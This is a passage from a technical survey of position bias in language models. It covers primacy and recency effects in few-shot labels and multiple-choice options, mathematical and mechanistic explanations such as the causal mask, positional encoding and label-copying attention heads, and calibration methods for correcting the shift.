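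By contrast, *Exploiting Primacy Effect to Improve Large Language Models* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2025) found that fine-tuning strengthened primacy in multiple-choice questions, and suggests that models learn it from human-like patterns in the training data. FLOR's results also show that tuning does not automatically weaken the effect. The effect probably depends more on what a model learns from tuning than on whether it was tuned.

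The recency test found no recency effect in any model. Several models chose B more often than C and C more often than D, so they favoured earlier options throughout the list. Yet models in the same study did show a recency effect with few-shot examples of film reviews. When three examples were negative and one was positive, the models predicted Negative less often if the positive example came last than if it came first. Since the same models can favour early options in a label list and late examples in a few-shot prompt, a single built-in preference for one end of the prompt is unlikely to explain both results.

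### Common words or favoured places?

Some apparent preferences for particular words may be position effects. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "Book" more often than "Artist" when it classified encyclopedia entries, and they attributed this to the word's frequency in the training text. Mina and colleagues repeated the experiment with the eight of the 14 labels that every model treats as a single unit of text. Their models over-predicted "Company" and "Book".

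The researchers then shuffled the label list before every prediction. The preference for "Company" disappeared, so it had come from the label's place in the list. The preference for "Book" remained. When they removed the list altogether, smaller FLOR models still over-predicted "Book" and "Nature", but neither label was the most common, judged by either a large collection of books or the models' own vocabulary.

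In their summary, they attribute to primacy and recency some effects that earlier work had attributed to common words. The shuffling result supports this for "Company" but not for "Book", and they say they could neither confirm nor rule out an effect of word frequency. Any study that infers a word preference from a list in fixed order has the same difficulty separating the word's effect from its position's, and shuffling the list is an easy way to solve this.

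### Forced placement in models of 2025 and 2026

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports forced-placement results for eight models, with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 14,000 exam questions from MMLU. The models answered directly or after reasoning step by step, with no examples or five. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the correct answer.

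| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, 5 examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
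| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Accuracy was generally highest when the correct answer was listed first. The largest gap was for Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy fell 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B in prompts with five examples.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much smaller gaps, but only the smallest model clearly fits this pattern. Without examples or reasoning, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times the gap of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. With so many questions, sampling error cannot explain differences of several points.

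Adding examples sometimes made the gap much larger, raising it from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 8.6 to 19.8 for Qwen3-30B. The researchers note that the correct letters in the examples may be unevenly distributed, and with five examples and only four letters, they must be. A model with majority label bias or a recency effect would then favour one letter in the new question, which would look like a preference for a position in the option list. Rotating the options inside the examples as well would separate the influence of the examples from a preference for position, but the researchers kept the examples fixed.

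The gaps were often larger in other languages than in English. With step-by-step reasoning and no examples, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English, 4.1 in Spanish, 6.0 in Arabic and Japanese, and 20.8 in Chinese. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, but 2.6 in Chinese. The non-English tests used 1,425 questions per language, so chance could explain a gap of about 2 points but not one of 20 or 30. DeepSeek-V4 was the steadiest, with no gap above 3.4 points in any of the five languages.

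### Preferences that knowledge hides

A small gap on exam questions does not show what a model would do in doubtful cases. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured this almost directly by hiding the questions in 400 multiple-choice items from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Three models saw only the four options, with the correct one in each position in turn.

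If a model ignored the content of the four options, its accuracy with the correct answer in a given position would equal how often it picks that position. These four shares add up to 100%, so the four accuracies would too. Any excess over 100% comes from the content, because some wrong options don't sound like real law.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last position 45% of the time and the first only 8%. Its accuracy rose from 12% when the correct answer was first to 65% when it was last. Its accuracies for the four positions added up to 143%. They would have added up to about 100% if the model had ignored the content, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6, the stronger model on this test, picked the four positions almost equally often and scored about 50% wherever the correct answer was, for a sum of 201%.

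Ovcharov also ran a larger set of models on 8,128 of these questions, again without the question text but with the options in their published order. The correct answer came first in 29% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, but most of the other models avoided the first option. Mistral Large 3 chose it in 5% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in 2% and the second option in 59%. DeepSeek's model was one of the steadiest in Li and colleagues' tests with reasoning. The material and the language differ, but the contrast suggests that its small gap there came more from its ability to answer the questions than from a lack of position bias.

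Hiding the question is an artificial test, since a model might guess differently when the question is missing than when it is merely hard. But the test may still be relevant to classification, which also includes cases where the right label is unclear. The results also make it unsafe to assume that recent models favour the first option whenever they are uncertain.

Some current models show no measurable preference for any answer position in ordinary use. Ok and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on 535 exam questions, each asked under four rotations, and each letter's share of the answers stayed within about a percentage point of 25%. However, when Zhang and colleagues reversed the options given to GPT-6 Luna Decisions, 92–100% of the decisions that changed moved to the option now listed first. A decision model can therefore be sensitive to option order even when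 the language model it is built on is not.

### Does reasoning first reduce the effect?

In Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, asking a model to reason before it answered barely changed how evenly it chose among the positions in the label list, though reasoning might be expected to make it consider more of the options. On a scale where 0% means perfectly even, the four datasets they compared scored 19% to 58% without reasoning, and reasoning changed none of these scores by more than 0.3 points.

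Guo and Vosoughi told their models to analyse all the choices in a short explanation before choosing. The unevenness fell in 39 of the 55 combinations of model and task for which they report a change, and rose in 15. It fell on every task for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 but rose on every task for the 13-billion-parameter version. The effect of reasoning therefore depended on the model, and model size does not explain the differences.

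In Li and colleagues' English tests without examples, reasoning reduced the gap in six of eight models. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's grew from 1.6 to 3.4. With five examples, reasoning reduced the gap in every model except GPT-5.2, whose gap grew from 2.2 to 8.1. Li and colleagues also report that "thinking models", which are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, are "nearly immune to position bias".

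The evidence for this last claim is thin. Only two models were tested in thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both from the same company. Thinking mode reduced the differences between positions for V3.2, but V4-Pro's were already so small without it that there was little to reduce. The large gaps in Chinese and Arabic come from models without a thinking mode switched on, so they don't directly contradict the claim. They do show that the gap can be small in English after step-by-step reasoning and still be large in another language. Only a test of more thinking models in more languages could show whether longer reasoning removes that larger gap.

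A thinking model with no gap could still change many of its answers when the options are reordered. Llama did so in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, even after reasoning had removed most of its preference for particular letters.

*Tampered ML* (2026) found clear position effects in capable models that write out their thinking. The models chose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in only one of the two orders, usually the same one. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, even though its explanation identified the flaw in 92% of its correct choices. When the original was shown second, several models reported less confidence and produced longer chains of thought. The models were choosing between two long documents, not labels in a list, but the results show that extended reasoning does not always prevent position effects.

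*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning strengthened position bias in four small models. It estimated the bias from choices that reveal attitudes to risk, with 0 meaning no bias. Reasoning raised the estimate from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B, and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B, the estimate went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the bias changed direction and became stronger.

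These choices depend on taste and have no correct answer, which may explain why the results differ from those on the exam questions. There, reasoning can replace a guess with a known answer, so position has less influence. If this is right, reasoning should reduce the effect of position most for labels with a definite answer and least for matters of judgement, such as whether a mild review is neutral or positive.

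### The letter or the place

In an ordinary option list, the first option is always A. A model that answers A too often may be biased toward the first position or toward the letter itself, which is also a common English word. Neither random shuffling nor forced placement can separate these biases if the contents move but the letters stay in place. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) used forced placement and found that some models avoided D, but acknowledges that either the letter or its position at the end could be the cause.

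*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) describes a design that separates them. One test reverses the letters while the contents stay in place, and another reverses the lines while each letter stays with its content. With the radiator question, the two possible preferences lead to different answers:

| List, from top to bottom | Model that always answers "A" | Model that always picks the top line |
|---|---|---|
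| A heat, B light, C solar, D electrical | heat | heat |
| D heat, C light, B solar, A electrical | electrical | heat |
| D electrical, C solar, B light, A heat | heat | electrical |

The drawback is that lists starting with D are rare, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary ones.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues moved the letters across positions and concluded that models' preference for certain letters outweighed any preference for positions, according to a review of the dispute in *GYROval* (2026). *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) was less definite. It found that shuffling the options together with their letters changed the bias by amounts that varied widely between models. When the researchers replaced A to D with rare symbols that have no natural order and shuffled those, every model still favoured some symbols, but the bias changed unpredictably.

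Ovcharov's results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first option because of its position rather than its label. With the question hidden, it chose that option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters as labels, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. A bias against the letter A would not explain the similar rate for the digit 1. However, each set of labels appeared in its usual order, so the model could still be avoiding whichever symbol normally comes first. Rare symbols with no usual order rule out that possibility but make the list less natural. The labels did affect how strongly Sonnet favoured the last option, so its preferences do not depend on position alone.

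In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions rather than answer them, and recorded where each model put the correct answer, with and without letters labelling the options. With letters, Llama models tended to put it under A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models under B, and Gemini models under B or C. Without letters, the correct answer moved further towards first place across the models, so the letters had been weakening a primacy effect in this task.

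Writing a question is a different task, because the model probably generates the right answer before the wrong ones. The result still matters for classification, where prompts often name the labels in words, as in "Positive or Negative", without letters. The bias measured on lettered options may differ in size or direction on such prompts. Testing them only requires swapping the words, but with just two labels, each swap moves both, so it cannot show whether being first makes a label more likely to be chosen or being last makes it less likely.

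## Mathematical models and internal measurements of position effects

Counting labels shows which position a model favours, but not why. One proposed cause is the architecture, the fixed plan by which a network passes information from one part of the prompt to another. Other proposed causes are components that copy recent labels and patterns that models learn from their training text. Researchers study these causes with simplified mathematical models and by measuring what happens inside networks with downloadable weights.

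### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer divides the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. A stack of layers updates these vectors. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector. In the film review prompt, the last token is the colon after "Sentiment", so the examples can affect the prediction only through that colon's vector.

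Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. For each token, a layer scores the tokens that token can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of their vectors. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, and each head has its own learned way of scoring.

Three other parts of the design influence position effects. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Residual connections add the attention average to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector keeps some of the token's own content. The positional encoding makes attention scores depend on the tokens' positions. ALiBi does this by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens. RoPE, which is more common, rotates the vectors used for scoring by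 an angle that depends on position, so that the score reflects the distance between the tokens.

### Why stacked layers favour early tokens

The causal mask gives early tokens an advantage even if every layer weights all available tokens equally. The table shows how much each token in a four-token prompt contributes to the last token's vector, assuming equal weighting and no residual connections or positional encoding.

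| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

In the second layer, token 4 again averages four vectors, but the first layer has already mixed them. Token 1 could attend only to itself, so its vector is unchanged. It makes up half of token 2's vector, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's. Token 1's share of the new average is therefore ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 52%. Token 4's content is only in its own vector, so its share is ¼ × ¼ = 6%.

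Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the first token's share also approaches 100% as layers are added when the attention weights are unequal. Attention weights can be small but never zero. Suppose every token gives the first token a weight of at least ε in every layer. The share that comes from all the other tokens then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ε per layer, because the first token can attend only to itself. If ε were 0.05, the other tokens would supply at most about 29% after 24 layers and 0.6% after 100. In a real model ε could be far smaller, so the theorem doesn't predict how far a model with a given number of layers drifts toward the first token.

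Positional encoding pulls the other way. With an ALiBi penalty of $m$ per token of distance, the weight on a token $d$ places back is roughly proportional to $e^{-md}$ in each layer. Over two layers, information can cover that distance by $d + 1$ routes, since it can pause at any token along the way or make the whole jump in either layer. Every route has the same total penalty, so the combined influence is roughly proportional to $(d+1)e^{-md}$. For $t + 1$ layers, Wu and colleagues' result is

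$$\text{influence at distance } d \;\sim\; \binom{t+d}{d}\,e^{-md},$$

where the binomial coefficient counts the routes. This expression peaks at about $d = t/(e^m - 1)$. With 25 layers and a penalty of 0.5, the peak is 37 tokens before the end of the prompt, and with a penalty of 0.1 it is about 230 tokens before the end. Stronger distance decay therefore favours recent text, while more layers favour earlier text. The formula leaves out factors that depend on content, which could move the peak. RoPE has a similar but much weaker effect if the model relies mainly on the parts of the vector that rotate slowly.

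Wu and colleagues tested this on small attention networks with a task much like few-shot classification. Each sequence contained eight labeled items, followed by a query from the same class as at least one of them. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. In the test, the same item appeared in two positions with different labels, only one of which counted as correct. They then made the label in the other position the correct one and compared the accuracies.

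Deeper networks were more biased towards the earlier position, whichever positional encoding they used. Distance decay reduced this bias, and an ALiBi-type penalty reduced it more than RoPE did. Because the training data was not biased towards any position, this is good evidence that the architecture alone can produce a primacy effect among examples, at least in small networks.

### A formula for influence

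In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculated how much influence each position has in the equal-weights example when the prompt is very long. Influence here means how strongly the last token's final vector responds to a small change in the input at a given position. Let $x$ be that position as a fraction of the prompt's length, so $x$ is near 0 at the start and 1 at the last token.

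With one layer, the last token averages the whole prompt evenly, so the influence is 1 everywhere. With two layers, information from $x$ can first move to any position $z$ between $x$ and 1. A token at $z$ averages only the part of the prompt before it, which has length $z$, so it gives each position there a weight of $1/z$. Adding up all the possible stops gives

$$\rho_2(x) = \int_x^1 \frac{1}{z}\,dz = \ln\frac{1}{x}.$$

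This is 2.30 at $x = 0.1$, 0.69 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $x = 0.9$. A third layer repeats the step, with $\ln(1/z)$ as the influence of each stop:

$$\rho_3(x) = \int_x^1 \frac{1}{z}\,\ln\frac{1}{z}\,dz = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^2.$$

Continuing in the same way gives the general formula for $H$ layers,

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

The total influence is always 1, but it shifts quickly towards the start of the prompt as layers are added. The first tenth of the prompt has 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two, 60% with three and 80% with four.

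Chowdhury then added residual connections. In each layer, a token's new vector combines a share $1 - \alpha$ of its previous vector with a share $\alpha$ from attention. The last token's original content can therefore persist through all $H$ layers, which gives that token an extra influence of $(1-\alpha)^H$. On a graph, this appears as an isolated spike at $x = 1$. With two layers and $\alpha = ½$, the spike holds 25% of the total influence, and the rest follows the curve $0.5 + 0.25\ln(1/x)$, which still falls from the start of the prompt to the end.

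The spike shrinks with each added layer. With 24 layers it holds about 8% of the total if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but only 0.000006% if $\alpha$ is ½. A deep network therefore has a noticeable spike only if attention adds little in each layer.

### Checks on untrained and trained networks

The equal-weights assumption suits an untrained network, because random weights produce attention scores close to zero for every pair of tokens. Chowdhury measured influence in an untrained 24-layer network with the design of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Over 2,048 tokens, the measured curve had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theoretical one. Switching off RoPE made almost no difference, as expected, since rotating random vectors leaves their scores just as random. In untrained GPT-2 networks, influence was also greatest at the two ends of the text.

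Chowdhury averaged the curve for the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B over 200 texts, and it was still U-shaped. The influence at the end, which had been a spike on one token before training, now covered the last 10% to 15% of the text. When a text consisted of several documents joined together, new peaks also appeared at the boundaries between them.

Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training does not overcome the U shape that the architecture creates. However, the ratio of the highest influence to the lowest rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards. Training therefore made the middle weaker, perhaps because the ends of a text are often the most useful for predicting the next word. Comparing the two curves doesn't show how much of the trained model's U shape comes from its architecture.

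A related theory, presented in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, February 2026), fits trained models much more closely. It uses a value of $\alpha$ estimated for each layer of a trained model from the sizes of the vectors before and after attention, rather than a fixed value. In this theory, the causal mask moves influence towards the start, while residual connections and distance decay keep more of it near the end. Together, these effects often produce a U-shaped pattern, though the paper includes an example in which the middle has the most influence.

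They tested the theory on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and three collections of text, which makes 30 comparisons. They defined the distance between two influence curves as how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one curve into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The average distance between the predicted and measured curves was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections and 0.60 for a version that fixed $\alpha$ at ½ in every layer.

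Measuring influence a different way, by blanking out one token at a time, gave a similar result, with an average distance of 0.10. The researchers also made the attention output of six models 20% weaker or stronger. The theory correctly predicted whether influence would rise or fall at each end of the text in all 24 cases, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

The last test makes it unlikely that the close fit is a coincidence. But Herasimchyk and colleagues took some of the theory's inputs from trained models, including $\alpha$ and, for models with RoPE, the average flow of information between positions. Their results therefore support this account of how the layers combine but do not show that the architecture determined those inputs.

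### Does influence explain the choice of label?

The last token in a few-shot prompt belongs to the query, not the last example, so the spike at the end of the influence curve doesn't explain why a model would favour the last example's label.

The rest of Chowdhury's curve predicts the opposite. Suppose four examples and a query each take up a fifth of the prompt. In the two-layer case with $\alpha = ½$, the examples have, in order, 23%, 16%, 13% and 12% of the influence, and the query has 36%, including the spike. With equal attention weights, the mask and residual connections would therefore produce a primacy effect among the examples, whereas GPT-3 favoured the last label.

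Distance decay could reverse this order, because it gives the last example an advantage over earlier ones. The broader peak at the end of the trained Qwen2 model's curve might also reverse it, but only if the peak extends beyond the query. In the prompt with four examples, the last 10% to 15% of the text lies entirely within the query. With 25 examples of the same length as the query, that span would also include the last two or three examples. The peak's width could differ in a few-shot prompt, since Chowdhury measured it on ordinary documents.

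Influence also measures the size of an example's effect but not its direction. If a small change to the last example strongly affects the final vector, the example could be making its own label more likely or less likely. High influence doesn't mean high accuracy either, because a misleading example can have as much influence as a helpful one. Chowdhury explicitly doesn't claim that the measure reflects accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work.

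An influence curve for the whole prompt is also not enough to predict which label in a list a model will favour. In a multiple-choice prompt, the options usually come after the question, near the end, where a U-shaped curve would give the last option the most influence. Yet most of the models from 2023 and 2024 favoured the first option.

### Attention to the ends of a list

Liu and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attention to few-shot prompts in their experiment on predicting numbers from ten variables. For each solved case, they added up the attention weights from the predicted number and averaged them over the model's heads. The first and last cases received more attention than those in the middle, as did the first and last variables within each case.

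The pattern reappeared with 20 different cases. When the researchers shuffled the variables, whichever ones were at either end received more attention, so the pattern depended on position rather than on particular variables. They call this pattern a plausible but partial explanation for the changes in the model's predictions.

Attention weights can mislead because a head can give a token a large weight and take almost no information from it. *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that the last token of Qwen-2.5-72B gave 80% to 90% of its attention to the first token in the first half of the model's 80 layers. Gao and Gao found that heads which copy labels attend to the start of the prompt when they have nothing to copy, and then favour no label, so a large weight there is not necessarily a primacy effect.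 Researchers call such a position an attention sink. It receives the attention a head does not use elsewhere, because the weights have to add up to 1.

A better test for Llama would be to change the content of one case at a time and see whether changes at the ends affect the prediction more than changes in the middle. Liu and colleagues did not report such a test.

### What the last token's vector contains

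Pham and colleagues also examined the vector from which the model predicts its answer. They placed five examples in all 120 possible orders before the same query and recorded the last token's vector after the final layer. A standard program then sorted the 120 vectors into 20 groups by similarity.

Orderings in the same group tended to share their first example and, to a lesser extent, their last. The pattern held on average over 100 prompts, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-2.5 and in tasks that included sentiment classification, arithmetic and letter puzzles. The next word depends only on the vector the model computes from the prompt, so similar vectors should usually lead to similar answers.

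This result is more relevant to few-shot prompting than an influence curve for ordinary text is. The query was the same every time, so only the order of the examples could have caused the groups. But the groups don't show which label a model favours. If a model gave similar answers whenever the same positive review came first, the answers could still lean towards either Positive or Negative. The stronger grouping by first example is therefore compatible with a recency effect in the labels.

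Pham and colleagues also measured influence in each tenth of the prompt, leaving out the last token. The curve was again U-shaped and higher at the start. However, with five examples and a query, the last tenth of the prompt lies mostly in the query, so a peak there is weak evidence about the last example's influence.

To find the cause of the U shape, the researchers trained small 12-layer networks with and without the causal mask and with three types of positional encoding. Early tokens had markedly more influence only in the networks with the mask. This supports the causal-mask account more directly than measurements on already trained models do, because the researchers changed the suspected cause.

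The influence of late tokens was less consistent. Without the mask, it stayed high with one type of positional encoding but not with RoPE or with an encoding learned during training. It therefore seems to depend on how the mask and the encoding interact, and the researchers say they do not fully understand it.

### Heads that copy labels

Heads that copy from earlier text offer a more specific explanation for recency. *Induction heads* predict the next token by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. In the sequence A B C A B, they predict C because C followed the first B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that induction heads depend on heads in earlier layers. In this example, one of those earlier heads adds information about the first B to the vector for C, so that the induction head can find C when it reaches the second B.

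In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that small models became better at using earlier text when induction heads appeared during training, and worse when the researchers removed those heads, according to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave several open language models a list in which one token appeared twice. The models usually gave the highest probability to the token that had followed its first appearance. Removing the strongest induction heads weakened this tendency much more than removing random heads.

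In the film review prompt, "Sentiment:" appears before every label and again at the end of the query. An attention head that copies what followed earlier instances of "Sentiment:" could copy any of the four labels, in proportion to its attention to each. Equal attention would produce majority label bias. If the four examples instead got attention weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the last two labels would get 70% of the total. This would favor Negative after PPNN and Positive after NNPP, which is a recency effect.

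After PPPN, these weights would still favour Positive, by 60% to 40%, whereas GPT-3 overwhelmingly predicted Negative. For copying to explain this, the last example would have to receive more attention than the other three combined, unless the model was also biased towards the word "Negative". The experiments on induction heads show that models copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, but not that the most recent occurrence gets so much more weight.

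*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama-7B and GPT-J, an older open model, using prompts with the invented labels "foo" and "bar". Switching off the six heads that most strongly promoted the correct label cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% on average. With only two labels, accuracy that far below 50% means the model usually gave the wrong one.

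The result shows that a few heads can determine the label, but not whether their effect depends on meaning or position. Each prompt had two examples of one class followed by two of the other. The query always belonged to the second class, so a model that repeated the last label would have scored 100%.

The same study suggests that recency bias comes from positional encoding. Removing the encoding's effect in the important heads reduced the bias by 17%, which supports the idea but leaves most of the bias unexplained. The researchers suggest that the rest could come from positional encoding in other parts of the network, but it could also have another cause.

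### Heads that suppress the latest label

Gao and Gao give a more complete account of how small base models choose between two labels. They studied models from the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 families, mostly by replacing part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from a slightly different prompt. If the answer changes, the replaced part must carry information that affects it.

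In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers add information about an example's class to the vector of its label. For instance, if "foo" follows a friendly review, the vector for "foo" then contains both the label and the information that the review was friendly. When the model reaches the query, about ninety heads in later layers attend to the labels of examples in the same class as the query and copy those labels.

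Another group, of about two dozen heads, makes the most recent label less likely, whatever the query. Gao and Gao call them *brakes*. Removing these heads almost tripled the model's preference for the correct label (the difference between the two labels' log probabilities), but it also biased the model towards the most recent label, which the brakes counteract in the intact model.

Differences in how strongly attention heads suppress the latest label could explain why models with the same basic architecture have different position effects. If the suppression is too weak, the model has a recency effect, and if it is too strong, the model avoids the latest label. Gao and Gao found the same types of heads in Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They did not show that differences in suppression account for the different results reported for GPT-3, Mistral or the large models of 2026.

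Some attention heads depend on the last label as much as the heads that copy it do, but they make the model less likely to repeat it. Influence and attention are therefore not enough to predict which label the model will choose.

Copying and architecture can both help explain the recency effect. Copying alone does not explain why attention heads favour recent labels, and distance decay from positional encoding is one possible cause.

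### Habits from the training text

A model might also favour certain positions because they were useful during training. News articles often begin with the main facts, and the next word in a text usually depends heavily on the last few sentences. A model that learns these patterns could apply them to a list of examples or options where they don't hold.

Wu and colleagues tested this idea in two-layer networks, using the same task with eight labelled items. This time, in the training sequences, the query always belonged to the class of the first or last item. Networks with positional encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst when the answer was in the middle. The researchers did not see this U shape when the training data favoured no position or was biased in the other ways they tried.

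Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour the first item but not the last, although both were equally useful in training. The mask biased them towards early items, and they could learn a position effect only if it matched that bias. The position effects therefore depended on both the training data and the architecture.

Instruction-tuned models provide larger-scale evidence that architecture alone does not determine the size of a position effect. Instruction tuning changes a model's weights but normally leaves its mask, residual connections and positional encoding unchanged. In tests by Mina and colleagues, tuning almost removed the strong primacy effect of the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model, partly by raising the model's accuracy.

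Such comparisons show that training affects position bias, but not which texts cause it. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that models learn primacy from human-like patterns in their data, but this remains a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a language model on the same documents, one with the paragraphs in their original order and one with them shuffled, and compare how often each copy chooses the first option or the last example's label.

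## Tests of calibration as a correction

An ordering that pushes almost every review towards Positive may still leave good reviews with higher scores than bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found this with a GPT-3 prompt that produced many false positives. If they counted a review as positive only when its Positive probability exceeded 68%, instead of the usual 50%, accuracy reached 94%. Finding that threshold takes labelled reviews, which users of few-shot prompts normally lack. Calibration methods try to estimate the shift without them and then remove it. (Elsewhere, "calibration" often means matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy, which is a different aim.)

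### Measuring the shift with an empty case

Zhao and colleagues called their method contextual calibration. For the film review prompt, it works like this:

1. Keep the instruction and the examples in their order, but put "N/A" in place of the query.
2. Record the label probabilities. There is no review to judge, so an unbiased model should give each label 50%. In Zhao and colleagues' example, GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.
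3. Divide the label probabilities of every later case by the recorded ones, and rescale the results to sum to one.

Suppose a review gets 55% Positive and 45% Negative. Dividing gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18, or about 43% and 57% after rescaling, so the label changes to Negative. Positive now wins only if its original probability exceeds 61.8%. In general,

$$q(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{P(y \mid \text{N/A}, C)},$$

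where $x$ is the query, $y$ a label, and $C$ the rest of the prompt. With two labels, this subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every case, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Here the log-odds of Positive fall by 0.48 for every review.

Because $C$ includes the order of the examples, each ordering needs its own measurement. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* gives an example in which film reviews were labelled "ancient" and "modern" instead of "positive" and "negative". When the two labels alternated, three of five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When the same examples were grouped by label, all five models answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. A correction measured under the first ordering would have made the bias under the second worse.

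### Higher accuracy, but still a wide spread

Contextual calibration raised GPT-3's accuracy considerably, especially where it had been low. The table shows Zhao and colleagues' four-example results as mean accuracy and standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Task | Parameters | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.7 billion | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 71.1 ± 8.5 |
| AG News | 175 billion | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
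| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| SST-2 | 175 billion | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| DBPedia | 2.7 billion | 61.0 ± 12.8 | 66.0 ± 7.5 |
| DBPedia | 175 billion | 84.6 ± 5.8 | 86.9 ± 4.0 |

Calibration also reversed the drop in accuracy that a single example had caused on DBPedia. The smaller model's calibrated accuracy rose from 38.7% with no examples to 61.6% with one.

The standard deviations come from five different sets of examples, each in one arbitrary order, so they don't show how well the method handles reordering. Lu and colleagues tested that directly by calibrating the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 under every ordering of the examples. Accuracy was much higher than without calibration, but it still varied widely across orderings. Either "N/A" measures the shift too roughly, or some orderings also make the model worse at telling good reviews from bad ones.

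There is good evidence that the measurement is rough. On film reviews with one example, Zhao and colleagues got 66.5% accuracy without calibration, 69.1% when they used "the" as the empty case, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." None of these inputs expresses an opinion about a film, yet they lead to different corrections. For their main results, the researchers averaged over "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a hidden word.

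### Random words from the task's own texts

A task's vocabulary can also bias a model towards one label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J to classify random words as hateful or neutral. The model favoured neither label when the words were random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 95% when they were drawn at random from a collection of tweets used to test hate speech detection. Testing the model with "N/A" cannot reveal this bias, because "N/A" contains none of the task's vocabulary.

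Their method, domain-context calibration, therefore replaces "N/A" with random words drawn from the task's unlabelled texts, as many as an average text contains. It repeats this $M = 20$ times and averages the label probabilities:

$$\bar P(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar P(y \mid C)}.$$

If the average is 95% "hate" and 5% "neutral", calibration labels a tweet that scores 90% "hate" and 10% "neutral" as neutral, because dividing each score by its average gives about 0.95 for "hate" (0.90 / 0.95) and 2 for "neutral" (0.10 / 0.05).

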